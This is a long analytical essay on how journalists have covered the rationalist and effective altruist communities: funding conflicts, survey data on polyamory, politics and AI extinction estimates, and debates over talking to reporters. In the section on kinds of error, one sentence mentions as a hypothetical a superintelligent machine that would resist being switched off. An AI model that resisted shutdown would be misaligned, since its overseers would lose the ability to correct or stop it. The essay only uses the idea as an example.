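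The Browser's *Rationalist Life* credits Asterisk's article on rationalist cults to Ozy Brennan, who had led the 2024 solstice celebration. Brennan called the community as a whole "remarkably functional", but partly blamed its "marketing" for the groups that went wrong. In Asterisk, Brennan made a more specific criticism than most hostile reporters have made, arguing that the Sequences implicitly promise young readers an art of thinking that will solve all their problems.

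### Journalism that donors pay for

Chivers and Brennan had personal ties to the people they wrote about. Some newsrooms have financial ties as well. Vox started Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism, in 2018 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. In August 2022, Bankman-Fried's family foundation awarded it a grant for a reporting project, which Vox suspended after FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried's foundation had also promised money to ProPublica and The Intercept, which have no particular connection with the movement.

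The Tarbell fellowships, which began in 2022, train journalists to cover AI and help pay for them to work in newsrooms, including TIME and NBC News. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been a major funder. Critics object that a donor who fears AI is paying for reporters who inform the public about its dangers. Another possible conflict of interest is that Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, has invested in Anthropic.

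Vox's policy is to disclose such interests to readers. Its articles have disclosed the grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation and that James McClave, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund Future Perfect through his own foundation. They also disclose Vox Media's partnership with OpenAI, so Future Perfect's possible conflicts of interest do not all favor the same side. Tarbell responds that its donors have no say over stories, which the host newsrooms edit.

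Kelsey Piper's work for Future Perfect is good evidence that a reporter can be close to the community and still damage its patrons. Days after FTX failed, she published messages in which Bankman-Fried agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He complained that he had thought he was talking to a friend. In 2024 she revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and then that Sam Altman's signature was on related documents. Altman and Piper had been the two people quoted in Alexander's defence in the 2021 Times article.

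Donors are most likely to influence which subjects get covered, and those stories can't show that effect. Even if nobody censors a fellow, the newsroom has still hired a reporter to cover AI instead of housing or schools. Disclosure helps readers judge a particular article, but they still can't know which articles a newsroom would have published with different funding.

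## Recurring details, checked against surveys and later events

For more than a decade, both friendly and hostile writers have drawn on the same small set of details: a self-taught prophet, a Harry Potter novel, polyamory, group houses, high IQ scores, billionaire patrons, proximity to the far right and religious vocabulary. Most of these details are true of someone in the community, but repetition may lead readers to think they are true of nearly everyone. Surveys can test whether they are.

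### Ten articles and the details they share

The table lists the most noticeable details in ten long pieces published between 2012 and 2026, which are among the best-known articles on the subject. They include investigations, profiles, accounts of first visits and an essay. The table leaves out short news reports, which seldom have room for more than one or two such details, and stories about the Zizians, who had broken with the community. Because the pieces were chosen for their prominence, the table can't show how common a detail is in the coverage as a whole.

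| Article | Year | Details |
|---|---|---|
| "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", New York Observer | 2012 | Messianic founder, his IQ, sex lives, a billionaire patron, religious vocabulary |
| "Come With Us If You Want to Live", Harper's | 2015 | Harry Potter, average IQ, reactionaries, religious vocabulary |
| "The Doomsday Invention", New Yorker | 2015 | Religious vocabulary |
| "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", New York Times | 2021 | "Self-described" expert, group houses, rich investors, far-right neighbours |
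| TIME's investigation of effective altruism | 2023 | Polyamory, group houses, religious vocabulary |
| "DC vs. Silicon Valley", Politico | 2023 | Polyamory, a group house, a billionaire's foundation, religious vocabulary |
| "Among the AI Doomsayers", New Yorker | 2024 | Group houses, unconventional relationships, a billionaire's foundation |
| "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", New York Times | 2025 | Rich patrons, religious vocabulary |
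| Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, New York Times | 2025 | Prophet, Harry Potter, religious vocabulary |
| "Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse", Duncan | 2026 | Prophet, sex lives, religious vocabulary |

At least eight of the ten portrayals use religious vocabulary. This is the hardest detail to check, because a metaphor can't be false in the way a number can.

The prophet and the patrons are specific people, so a reporter can check claims about them against biographies and grant records. But a writer who mentions polyamory, group houses, IQ scores or far-right politics usually implies that they are typical of members.

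### What members report about themselves

Three surveys give the newest figures. The unofficial LessWrong survey for 2024 had 279 respondents, down from 3,083 in 2016. Its organiser opened another in December 2025, but LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey posts, listed no results from it by June 2026. The 2025 survey of Scott Alexander's readers had 5,975 respondents, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), though many of his readers don't consider themselves rationalists. The 2024 survey of effective altruists had 2,078 respondents.

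All three surveys were voluntary, and committed members of the community were probably more likely to respond. Just over half the LessWrong respondents had taken an earlier survey, and 27 per cent had written a post that reached the site's front page, which the organiser called an obvious selection effect. The figures for unusual habits are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the whole readership. They are also a poor guide to the few hundred people at the centre of the Berkeley scene, whom nobody has surveyed separately.

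| Detail | LessWrong survey, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Polyamory | 20.4% preferred it, 55.1% preferred monogamy, 24.5% had no preference or were unsure |
| Group houses | 19.0% lived with roommates, 39.9% with a partner, 23.1% alone |
| Harry Potter | 21.9% found the site through Yudkowsky's story |
| High IQ | Average of 137.4, from the 66 people who gave a score |
| Far-right politics | 1.2% chose "reactionary", 5.0% "conservative" |
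| Religion | 64.4% atheist and not spiritual, 4.0% committed theists |

Polyamory is much more common in these communities than among Americans generally, but most members don't practise it. Of the 270 who answered a question about current partners, only 15 had more than one. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Polyamory* reports that one of Alexander's reader surveys included 555 polyamorous men and 5,268 monogamous ones, so 9.5 per cent of those men were polyamorous. TIME's figure of 30 per cent for effective altruists was one person's estimate.

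Whether polyamory looks unusually common among rationalists depends heavily on the comparison. *polyamory is rational* (2019) was written by a polyamorous rationalist after a journalist phoned to ask about the connection. It compares the 17 per cent of American respondents in LessWrong's 2014 survey with an estimate that about 5 per cent of all Americans are openly non-monogamous. But in a YouGov poll of January 2020, quoted in Polyamory in the News' *New survey* (2020), 32 per cent of American adults described their ideal relationship as non-monogamous to some degree. The 5 per cent estimate is the better comparison, because YouGov's figure includes people who wanted only slightly less than complete monogamy.

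The figures on marriage are less striking. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, compared Alexander's readers with a long-running survey of the American public and found that 44 per cent of the readers were married, against 41 per cent of the public, although the readers were on average twelve years younger. The author warned that AI had written much of the code for the analysis and that readers should be "appropriately suspicious".

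The tight circle of employers, housemates and lovers that Huet and TIME described exists, but most of the people in these surveys are outside it. Fewer than one respondent in five can have lived in a rationalist group house, because the share living with roommates must include ordinary flat-sharers. Among LessWrong respondents, 9 per cent had ever had a relationship with someone they met through the community, about 13 per cent had definitely found a job or an employee there, and 65 per cent did not go to its meet-ups.

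Effective altruists are just as scattered. Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024*, found that 5.7 per cent of respondents lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the articles are set, and 6.7 per cent in London. Most lived outside the movement's main hubs. Reporters still have a reason to go to the hubs, because many of the most committed people live there. About half the respondents in London and Washington, and 72 per cent of those in Oxford, put themselves in the highest category of engagement, compared with 24 per cent in the United States as a whole.

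Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction is the best supported of the recurring details. Ten years after he last added to it, it was still the most common way people found LessWrong, so reporters who mention it are describing how a large share of members arrived.

The IQ scores are the least reliable of these details, and quoting a precise average mostly makes members sound vain. Fewer than a quarter of survey respondents gave a score, and people with disappointing scores have a reason to leave the question blank. A comment on Astral Codex Ten guessed that the blog's readers would average between 120 and 130 if properly tested, and suggested that many were reporting childhood results, which tend to run high. Even that lower estimate is well above the general average of 100.

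### Politics and religion

Three of the 258 LessWrong respondents who gave a political label chose "reactionary", while 94 chose "liberal", 71 "libertarian" and 46 "social democrat". Among effective altruists, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right. After Donald Trump's 2024 victory, 7.4 per cent of Alexander's readers viewed him favourably, up from 4.3 per cent the year before.

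Reporters who judge the community by its comment sections may be misled. Alexander wrote that the comments under his articles on crime seemed full of people demanding the harshest possible punishments. When he surveyed his readers, 86 per cent wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter. The result surprised him, and a visiting journalist is even less likely to guess what readers who don't comment think.

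These figures are evidence against the claim that the community is right-wing, but the New York Times made a slightly different claim in 2021. Metz was interested in ideas about race and in a few powerful readers. Someone can identify as liberal and still believe that genes explain racial differences in test scores, so political labels would not reveal that belief. A head count also doesn't measure influence, and one billionaire investor matters more to a story about power than a thousand graduate students do.

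Writers who call the community a secular religion mean that it fills the gap left by an ordinary one, so its high proportion of atheists doesn't refute them. Participation is a better test. Forty-one per cent of LessWrong respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which gives some support to Metz's description of them as a founding text. But only 22.5 per cent had ever been to a solstice celebration and 16.4 per cent went to meet-ups regularly, which would be low attendance for a congregation, though it is quite high for a website.

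### Expectations of catastrophe in the community

People in the community disagree about the apocalyptic belief they supposedly share. In his 2025 survey, Alexander asked readers for their opinion on existential risk from AI. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 17 per cent were extremely worried, 26 per cent somewhat worried, 22 per cent neutral, and 35 per cent not very worried or not worried at all.

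The LessWrong respondents were gloomier, giving a median probability of 30 per cent for a global catastrophe, but that question was not specifically about AI. In February 2026, 59 people at an event gave a median of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, according to a report on the effective altruists' forum. Effective altruists as a whole also prioritize causes other than AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* recounts that global health and poverty dominated their early surveys. In 2024 that cause still shared the top of the list with AI risk.

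### What AI researchers think

The most quoted evidence from outside the community is a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and received 2,778 replies. One version of its main question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 researchers who received that version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

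The survey comes from inside the community. AI Impacts, which ran it, is a MIRI offshoot, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, hosted the dinner parties that Marantz describes. A sceptic could say that the alleged sect polled scientists and reported that they agreed with it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey in its headline.

Grace answered such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She explained that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. The survey also paid respondents, which should have drawn in some people who did not care about the subject. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few unconcerned respondents can have quit when extinction came up.

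Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They also gave a median of 5 per cent, a result that can't have come from committed activists.

About 85 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and nobody knows how they would have answered. The known biases push the results in both directions. Women replied less often and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia also replied less often but gave higher risks. Grace does not regard the numbers as reliable forecasts. Someone who has never thought about a question may write "5 per cent" to mean "unlikely, but possible".

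In another survey of AI researchers, only 3 per cent gave an answer about existential risk when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a person can think extinction possible and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers accept some risk of extinction, but few treat it as their main concern.

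Newspapers simplified the AI Impacts result in a way that favoured the doomers. Scientific American summarised the headlines of January 2024 as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out disempowerment, which people might survive, and presented the median answer as a consensus, even though one researcher might answer zero and another 70 per cent.

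### The public and prominent outsiders

Polls of the public depend even more on how the question is worded. In the 2024 General Social Survey, 68 per cent of Americans were somewhat or extremely worried about AI taking over jobs. According to the LessWrong comparison, this wording explains why the public seemed more anxious about AI than Alexander's readers.

The Politico poll that found 63 per cent worried about AI destroying humanity is more relevant. The title of a December 2025 LessWrong post puts the share of Americans "aware" of the risk at only 24 per cent. People may agree that a danger is serious when a pollster describes it, even if they would never have raised it themselves.

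People who attend an event on AI risk can also be more pessimistic than any of these groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees at a Harvard event on the subject, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people already worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event.

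Well-known people outside the community have also continued to give warnings, including Roose in 2025 and, by September 2026, the heads of several AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", though several of its quotations date from 2023 or before. Because executives have a commercial interest in the subject, their warnings are weaker evidence than the researchers' answers.

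*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates of the chance of doom. They range from below 0.01 per cent for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 per cent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 per cent and Yudkowsky above 95 per cent. The list is second-hand and mixes several meanings of "doom", but it shows that Yudkowsky, the community's best-known figure, stands apart in his near-certainty. Many people who have never read the Sequences think AI might destroy humanity, but very few think it almost certainly will. Articles can therefore accurately describe Yudkowsky's near-certainty as a minority view, but not the worry itself as a sectarian belief.

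The newest figure is a median of 10 per cent, from 241 language models to which Kauk, a psychologist in Jena, put the AI Impacts question in November 2026. As Kauk points out, the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from human writing, including the published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Three claims that time has tested

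Some of the coverage made claims about the future, or about hidden power, that later events can help to judge.

**AI as a distant fantasy.** *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which describes a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013, notes that some people ignored the risks of superintelligence or "considered [them] science fiction". The researcher who, in the New Yorker, compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars was expressing a view still common in 2015. AI systems have since become far more capable, and Kauk writes that the question of extinction has moved "from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate".

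The sceptics were therefore wrong about how remote the subject was. That doesn't show they were wrong about the danger, because the doomers' argument requires more than capable machines. Paul Edwards's prediction in the Washington Post that people would stay in control for another 20 or 30 years can't be confirmed before the 2040s, though it could be proved wrong sooner.

**Effective altruism as finished after FTX.** The New Republic's 2026 headline, "The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism", implies that the movement had gone away. It had suffered after FTX collapsed. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) tracked the loss of trust that followed, and a reader of the 2024 survey calculated that about 40 per cent fewer people had answered it than in 2022.

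Some of those people may have left, and others may have skipped the questionnaire. The survey's staff tried to match respondents across years and found no sign that left-wing members had dropped out more often than centrists, as one reader had suspected. Those who remained rated their satisfaction with the community at around 7 out of 10. The share who mainly planned to earn money and give it away, the career path Bankman-Fried had made notorious, rose from 10.2 to 15 per cent. Although the movement had shrunk by at least one measure, by September 2026 it was still prominent enough for the Defense Department to denounce it by name.

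**Safety groups as secretly in control.** In an October 2023 headline, Politico described a billionaire's network as taking over Washington, and Fortune called the network's influence covert. The network was real, and it has probably grown. Washington's share of respondents to the survey of effective altruists has been rising for years and reached 3.8 per cent in 2024. *EA Survey 2024* tentatively links this to policy work.

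But people who controlled Washington would hardly have let the administration attack them as it did in September 2026. Those attacks show how easily a change of government could override the influence Politico documented three years earlier, under a different administration, but they don't disprove that the influence existed. Politico's own reporting showed that the claim of secrecy was weak from the start.

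### Three kinds of error, and who corrects them

The mistakes in this coverage are of three kinds, and a fact-checker would catch only one of them.

The simplest kind of error is a false statement. For example, IFLScience attributed Roko's sentence about a colleague's nightmares to Yudkowsky. Anyone can check the article against the original post, and a one-line correction would fix it.

A true detail can be unrepresentative. Harper's correctly reported that the 2013 survey found some reactionaries, but it omitted the percentage, which would have added only a few words and shown readers how few there were.

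Other details are true, and may be typical, but are irrelevant to the argument they accompany. Roose reported that Yudkowsky used to wear a golden top hat, which is fair material for a profile but has nothing to do with whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off. Relevance depends on what the writer is trying to establish. Shared houses also have no bearing on how such a machine would behave, but the one Marantz described was relevant to a conflict of interest.

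Published corrections are rare, even for plain mistakes. There seems to be none for IFLScience's misattribution or for Marie Claire's misdating of the deaths linked to the Zizians. When the Associated Press changed its account of the origin of the name "Zizians", it published the better version in a new article, which many readers of the original will not have seen.

Bloggers in the community have sometimes been more open about changes. Jessica Taylor added her critics' corrections to her post about MIRI, and Alexander added Vassar's denial to his comment beneath it. This was easy because they edited their own writing and the people they had written about were arguing with them on the same web page.

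A person who objects that a detail is unrepresentative or irrelevant is much less likely to get a correction than one who objects that it is false, because newspapers correct factual errors and the detail is usually accurate. Scott Aaronson's objections to the Times article on Slate Star Codex concerned wording and omissions, which the newspaper would not ordinarily correct.

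## Refusing interviews, and rules for dealing with reporters

Newspapers seldom correct a detail that is accurate but misleading, so people who feared such details had a reason to refuse interviews. "Don't talk to journalists" became common advice among rationalists, and the main effective altruism organisations gave members similar advice in politer terms. Many members thought the advice sensible, but others came to believe it had helped critics define the movement.

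### Public relations on LessWrong, 2010–2012

Members were arguing about their image well before most reporters had heard of them. In the 2010 LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a graduate student in mathematics blamed Yudkowsky for putting intelligent people off the subject of AI risk. Yudkowsky had said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that he knew of nobody else who could take over his project. The student reasoned that people who find one such claim absurd become less willing to consider the danger, or to be seen with anyone who does. The student concluded that donating to the Singularity Institute might do more harm than good, and urged donors to hold back until its staff took more care.

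According to the student, who admitted possibly misunderstanding him, Vassar thought people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much use.

The post appeared soon after the dispute over Roko's basilisk. A newcomer commented that anyone who knew LessWrong only from that dispute would reasonably suspect "some loony cult thing". Two members then scored the site against published lists of the signs of a cult. One concluded that it probably qualified, while the other found that only one of the six signs on a list by the sociologist Eileen Barker applied strongly. Someone else looked up Yudkowsky's pay, which was $88,610 in 2008.

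That October, the student admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that the posts had themselves been badly judged. In 2014 the student added a note to the first post saying that it relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute and no longer applied.

Another early post, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, argued that anyone who believed the institute was doing the most important work in the universe should care about its reputation, because it affected donations and how many people read the Sequences. In a different thread, a member who disagreed with this view asked why LessWrong should value David Gerard's good opinion more than a creationist's. The member thought a community even partly committed to "radical" honesty could not tolerate a public relations department.

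Yudkowsky's best-known rule about the press dates from the New York Observer's 2012 article on LessWrong. He removed the link to the article from the discussion thread, saying the site's policy was not to reward trolling with publicity or a higher Google ranking. He promised not to remove the link again, but politely asked members to leave it out. One member asked where this policy was written down, having found only an old essay about Yudkowsky's first experience of being in the news. In that essay, Yudkowsky recalled that he had assumed a hatchet job would require malice, but learned that a reporter might write one simply because it was an easy cliché.

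The member who had started the thread later restored the link with a "nofollow" tag, a request that search engines not count it. This gave Yudkowsky what he wanted and still let readers judge the article for themselves. Removing a link was much milder than banning a subject, since the discussion stayed open, but it aroused some of the same suspicion. In *Article about LW faith hope and singularity*, one commenter compared LessWrong to Scientology, speculating that the leaders were hiding their behaviour from less experienced followers. At least one new member had joined because of the Observer article.

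### The fidelity model and the Centre for Effective Altruism's guidance

Effective altruists worked out a more detailed theory of why publicity could hurt them. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, published on 4 May by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), compared mass media to the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. A channel's fidelity is how much of an idea's detail it preserves. This depends on how many ideas the channel can carry, how deeply it can explain them, whether listeners can respond, and whether the setting helps people change their minds. A long private conversation does well on all four measures, while a political argument on Twitter fails on all of them.

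Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the advice to take a well-paid job and donate much of the salary. William MacAskill had explained it, with many qualifications, in a 15-page philosophy paper. Newspapers reduced it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", which reached far more people. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* argues that this wider reach could be a disadvantage, because people who first meet a crude version and dislike it may be harder to persuade later. Early publicity could therefore reduce the number who eventually join. That assumes most of them would have liked the full version.

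Vaughan later accepted that some misunderstandings do little damage and that the idea of giving effectively was fairly safe to spread. A campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists also supported the model in general but argued in *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong* that effective altruists were misapplying it.

The practical advice was cautious but did not forbid interviews. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a guide to responding to journalists by 2018 and has revised it since. In a forum post introducing the guide, a CEA staff member told people not to give interviews on the spot and to assume that a reporter might quote anything they said before, during or after one. "Off the record" means different things to different reporters, and nobody can claim it after speaking. The staff member advised people who agreed to an interview to choose one to three points and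 rehearse them, and CEA offered to hold practice sessions. The staff member also wrote that good journalists don't mean to misrepresent anyone but work to tight deadlines. A commenter was much harsher, calling journalism "among the most dishonest professions in society".

Another commenter advised members never to say "People sometimes think EA is a cult, but it's not", because a reporter would probably print it and readers would conclude that the movement was almost a cult. The commenter, who had already seen such a denial in the subheading of an otherwise friendly article, recommended describing the movement's range of people and opinions instead.

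This is sound advice for someone who might raise the subject unprompted, but it is less useful when the reporter asks directly, because a speech about diversity can sound evasive. The advice was also public, and a writer for the Economist quoted it right after the sentence "Effective altruism is not a cult". The same writer had read CEA's annual report for 2020, in which the charity counted 137 "PR cases" and said it had learned of 78 per cent of interviews before they took place. CEA presumably meant to show that it was helping people prepare, but to an outsider the figures looked like an attempt to control what members said.

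CEA began to change course in 2022. About six months before FTX collapsed, a staff member announced more active communications work in *EA will likely get more attention soon* and described the existing advice on journalists as "mostly cautionary". In November, after the collapse, the follow-up post *Media attention on EA again* confirmed that this advice "still stands" and warned that public comments about FTX could have legal consequences. CEA also recommended that organisers of local groups politely decline interviews for the time being.

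### What interviews and refusals cost

Weeks later, Arepo (2022) argued in *Revisiting EA's media policy* that the cautious approach had never been based on research. Arepo reasoned that if supporters stay silent, reporters will hear mostly from opponents, and that reporters are likely to be kinder to people who are kind to them. Arepo also complained that CEA's promotion of a few approved speakers, above all MacAskill and Toby Ord, tied the movement's reputation to theirs. Bankman-Fried had been one of the few members encouraged to seek publicity.

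Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he wanted a less centralised policy but still considered "don't talk to journalists" a healthy norm, like not smoking. He said almost everyone he knew who had given an interview about the community in the previous ten years had regretted it. They felt reporters had twisted their words and given them no way to object.

Sebastian Schwiecker, founder of a German charity that promotes effective giving, had spoken to 20 or 30 journalists in three years, turned none down and had no bad experiences. He pointed out that he mostly discussed poverty, in a country where few people had heard of effective altruism. Habryka's friends were probably answering harder questions about AI, and he conceded that he might hear more about interviews that went badly.

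One case in the discussion dates from about 2014, when a reporter interviewed several effective altruists in Seattle for a story on young philanthropists, then criticised them for caring more about poverty abroad than about the opera. One interviewee said her quotation accurately reflected her opinion but made her "sound stupid", but two readers thought she came across well. One of them suggested that the article might attract the right kind of recruit.

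Refusing an interview doesn't prevent an article, because a reporter can usually find someone else to talk to. A commenter made this point on *Advice for journalists*, a LessWrong post by Nathan Young, who described treating reporters as "a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". Another effective altruist told Arepo that the worst articles about the movement generally contained no interviews with members, and that even a distorted quotation made them seem more human. Those articles may lack interviews partly because hostile writers are less likely to ask for them. Still, refusing to talk to a reporter who hasn't yet formed an opinion gives up one of the easiest ways to influence it.

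### Two articles about a hotel in Blackpool

Two publications wrote about a former hotel in the English seaside town of Blackpool, one after residents had refused to talk and the other after they had let its reporter in, which allows a rough comparison. Greg Colbourn, a former 3D-printing entrepreneur, bought the 17-room building for £100,000 and let effective altruists live there free for up to two years while they worked on their projects.

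Arepo encouraged the first reporter, from the Economist, to visit. Holly Morgan, who was running three retreats at the hotel and was nearly exhausted, was more doubtful. She had heard about friends' bad experiences, had read CEA's guide and worried that publicity would attract freeloaders. She told the reporter that the hotel could not receive visitors. He came anyway, saying his editor wanted the story that week, and the residents turned him away at the door. Colbourn later spoke to him off the record.

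The Economist's *Daytrippers and utilitarians* (2018) reported that none of the hotel's residents "was keen to talk". Its last paragraph instead quoted a neighbouring hotelier, who complained about a party and called the guests "noisy fuckers". The article also mentioned that the hotel welcomed visitors, partly to deter "cult-like tendencies". That phrase apparently came from the hotel, so the residents' refusal to talk was probably not why it appeared. But the refusal undermined the hotel's best answer to the suggestion of a cult, which was that it welcomed visitors.

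The Times had what it called "exclusive access". Its reporter let Colbourn explain effective altruism, quoted two residents by name and described several others' projects. The article has as many odd details as other features by first-time visitors, including faded portraits of dogs, a teenager who juggled while discussing utilitarianism, and a to-do list with "solve cancer" on it. But its tone is affectionate. The reporter compared the place to "a youth hostel for geniuses" and did not call it a cult.

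Access therefore gave Times readers the residents' own reasons for being there, which the Economist's last paragraph did not include, but it didn't make the residents seem less strange. Two articles can't show that access caused the difference in tone, because the reporters may have arrived with different opinions. Arepo thought the Economist's ending was a substitute for a proper look at the residents' work. Morgan did not know whether the reporter would have mocked them more or less if she had let him stay for several days.

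Giving reporters longer access has had mixed results. Aaronson spent many hours helping Cade Metz and was dismayed by the article. Katja Grace, whose dinner parties Andrew Marantz described in the New Yorker, was happy with his article, even though he called her "an oversharer". In *Talking to journalists*, she wrote that she had talked to perhaps hundreds of reporters, tried to say yes whenever they wanted to watch her, and could think of about two unfair results.

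Grace was not sure why this worked for her or whether it would be safe for anyone else. She suggested that people who complain may expect too much and consider a slightly imperfect summary a lie. Reporters may also become suspicious when they notice someone treating them as an enemy. She added that she might feel differently if she had more to hide. That condition matters most for people such as government employees, whose employers may expect them to stay publicly neutral, so even a friendly and accurate article could damage their careers.

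### Whether effective altruism hurt itself

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave Arepo the most detailed answer. He believed that CEA had tried to minimise coverage only from about 2017 to 2019 and had then become much more open to it. He also thought Arepo was exaggerating CEA's power, because the large organisations decided their own media strategies. In his view, the publicity for MacAskill's book in the summer of 2022 had made things worse, because effective altruism was still fresh in reporters' minds when FTX failed.

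He also argued that the movement might keep 95 per cent of its recruits, and make perhaps a fifth as many enemies, if it stayed out of the news. In most surveys he had seen, only about 5 per cent of members had come to it through the media, although most of the public had heard of it that way. The one-fifth figure was a guess, and Arepo doubted the 95 per cent figure, since people who join through a friend may have been more receptive because of an article they had read earlier and forgotten.

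Arepo interpreted the summer of 2022 differently, arguing that one book and one fraud would not have dominated the public's idea of the movement if newspapers had steadily run stories about malaria, farm animals and other causes for years. This seems more persuasive than Todd's version, which treats all coverage as alike. But no media policy could have made a famous donor's theft of customers' money look good, and reporters would have investigated Bankman-Fried's connections anyway.

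Todd's argument also works only for a movement that mainly needs recruits. A charity can do a lot of good with a few thousand committed but little-known donors. People who want governments to restrict AI need the support of voters and politicians, who won't spend a weekend at a conference to hear the ideas explained in full.

### The turn to publicity after 2023

That change of goal helps explain why some of the people who most distrusted the press began to seek its attention. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In 2024 MIRI, long known mainly for technical research, made policy and communications its priorities. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. That year Yudkowsky also agreed, despite his doubts, to a profile by Kevin Roose. By October 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had questioned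 several experts about the dangers of AI.

The old advice persisted. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Keep chasing AI safety press coverage* objected that seeking attention "even if they get the details wrong" seemed the opposite of the movement's principles. Another pointed out that the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory had been seeking press coverage for years with growing success, though only in some countries.

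In *Why Talk to Journalists*, a journalist who covers AI argued that if AI safety researchers stay silent, reporters will hear instead from company publicists and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The journalist thought misquotation was rarer than rationalists feared, and that rationalists had drawn too much from "the Cade Metz incident". A single quotation can also change what a story is about. When CNN reported on a suicide involving ChatGPT, a former OpenAI employee's anonymous remark about companies "rushing as fast as they can" linked the death to the race between them.

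The same journalist advised sources to agree with the reporter, before saying anything sensitive, on whom the reporter will name as the source and whether the reporter will quote or paraphrase. This protects a nervous source better than a vague request to speak "off the record", and still lets them talk. But the advice came from a reporter who was encouraging potential sources to call reporters, and one reader found the whole approach cynical and preoccupied with power.

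It is hard to tell whether the new openness improved the coverage. Roose's profile gave Yudkowsky's arguments more space than Metz's article on the "techno-religion" had, but two articles by different reporters, published six weeks apart, can't show a trend. Since 2023, AI has become much more capable, and prominent scientists and company employees have given similar warnings, either of which could have made reporters take the subject more seriously. Articles using "cult" and "prophet" continued to appear throughout 2026.

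Even the amount of coverage is disputed. Todd cited the list of press articles on 80,000 Hours' website as evidence of an increase after 2020. Arepo excluded the campaigns for two books from the same list and saw only a cycle with peaks in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2021. Neither measured tone. In the same discussion, John Maxwell suggested comparing articles that included interviews with articles that did not. He also proposed, partly as a joke, that members toss a coin to decide whether to talk to each reporter who called. This would address the main weakness of the Blackpool comparison, because friendly and hostile reporters would be equally likely to get an interview.

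## How rationalists and effective altruists answered the coverage

People who refused to talk to reporters could still reply on their own forums and blogs. Some denied that the community was a cult, some joked about the idea, and others criticised the press. A few tried to find out how true the charge was. The denials and jokes were mainly about the word "cult", while the best investigations were about what had happened to people.

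### A denial in ten parts

Soon after Cade Metz's article on the "techno-religion" appeared in August 2025, a rationalist posted a long reply on LessWrong. The writer went through all ten items on the first list of cult warning signs that came up on Google, to show that the list wasn't cherry-picked. The only sign that seemed to apply was that members feel they can never be good enough, and the writer admitted to feeling this way too.

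The writer also argued that critics were inconsistent, because Mormons, Muslims and Marxists have their own gatherings and strong values too, but few people would call them all cultists. The writer added that some bad incidents were inevitable among thousands of people over about 20 years, so critics should ask whether rationalists behave worse than other communities. That is a good question, but the post had no figures to answer it.

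Several of the ten answers look weaker beside what reporters and former members had already published.

| Warning sign | The post's answer | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders with no accountability | Rationalists have no central leadership | True of the movement, but Leverage's trainers had power over the people they counselled |
| No tolerance of criticism | Effective altruists ran a contest that paid their best critics | Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk for about five years |
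| Secret finances | GiveWell, an effective altruist charity, publishes its records, and Lighthaven's owners returned money from Bankman-Fried | The owners returned it in a court settlement |
| Abuse of members | Incidents, but no pattern, cover-ups or shaming of victims | Women told TIME and Bloomberg Businessweek that others had shut them out for complaining |
| Records of the group's abuses | Members do not dwell on being "abused" by critics | The sign refers to abuse *by* the group, which Zoe Curzi and two magazines had described |

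The answer on abuse is the most serious failure. The writer gave a confident "No" without mentioning the women's accounts, rather than disputing them or arguing that they were atypical.

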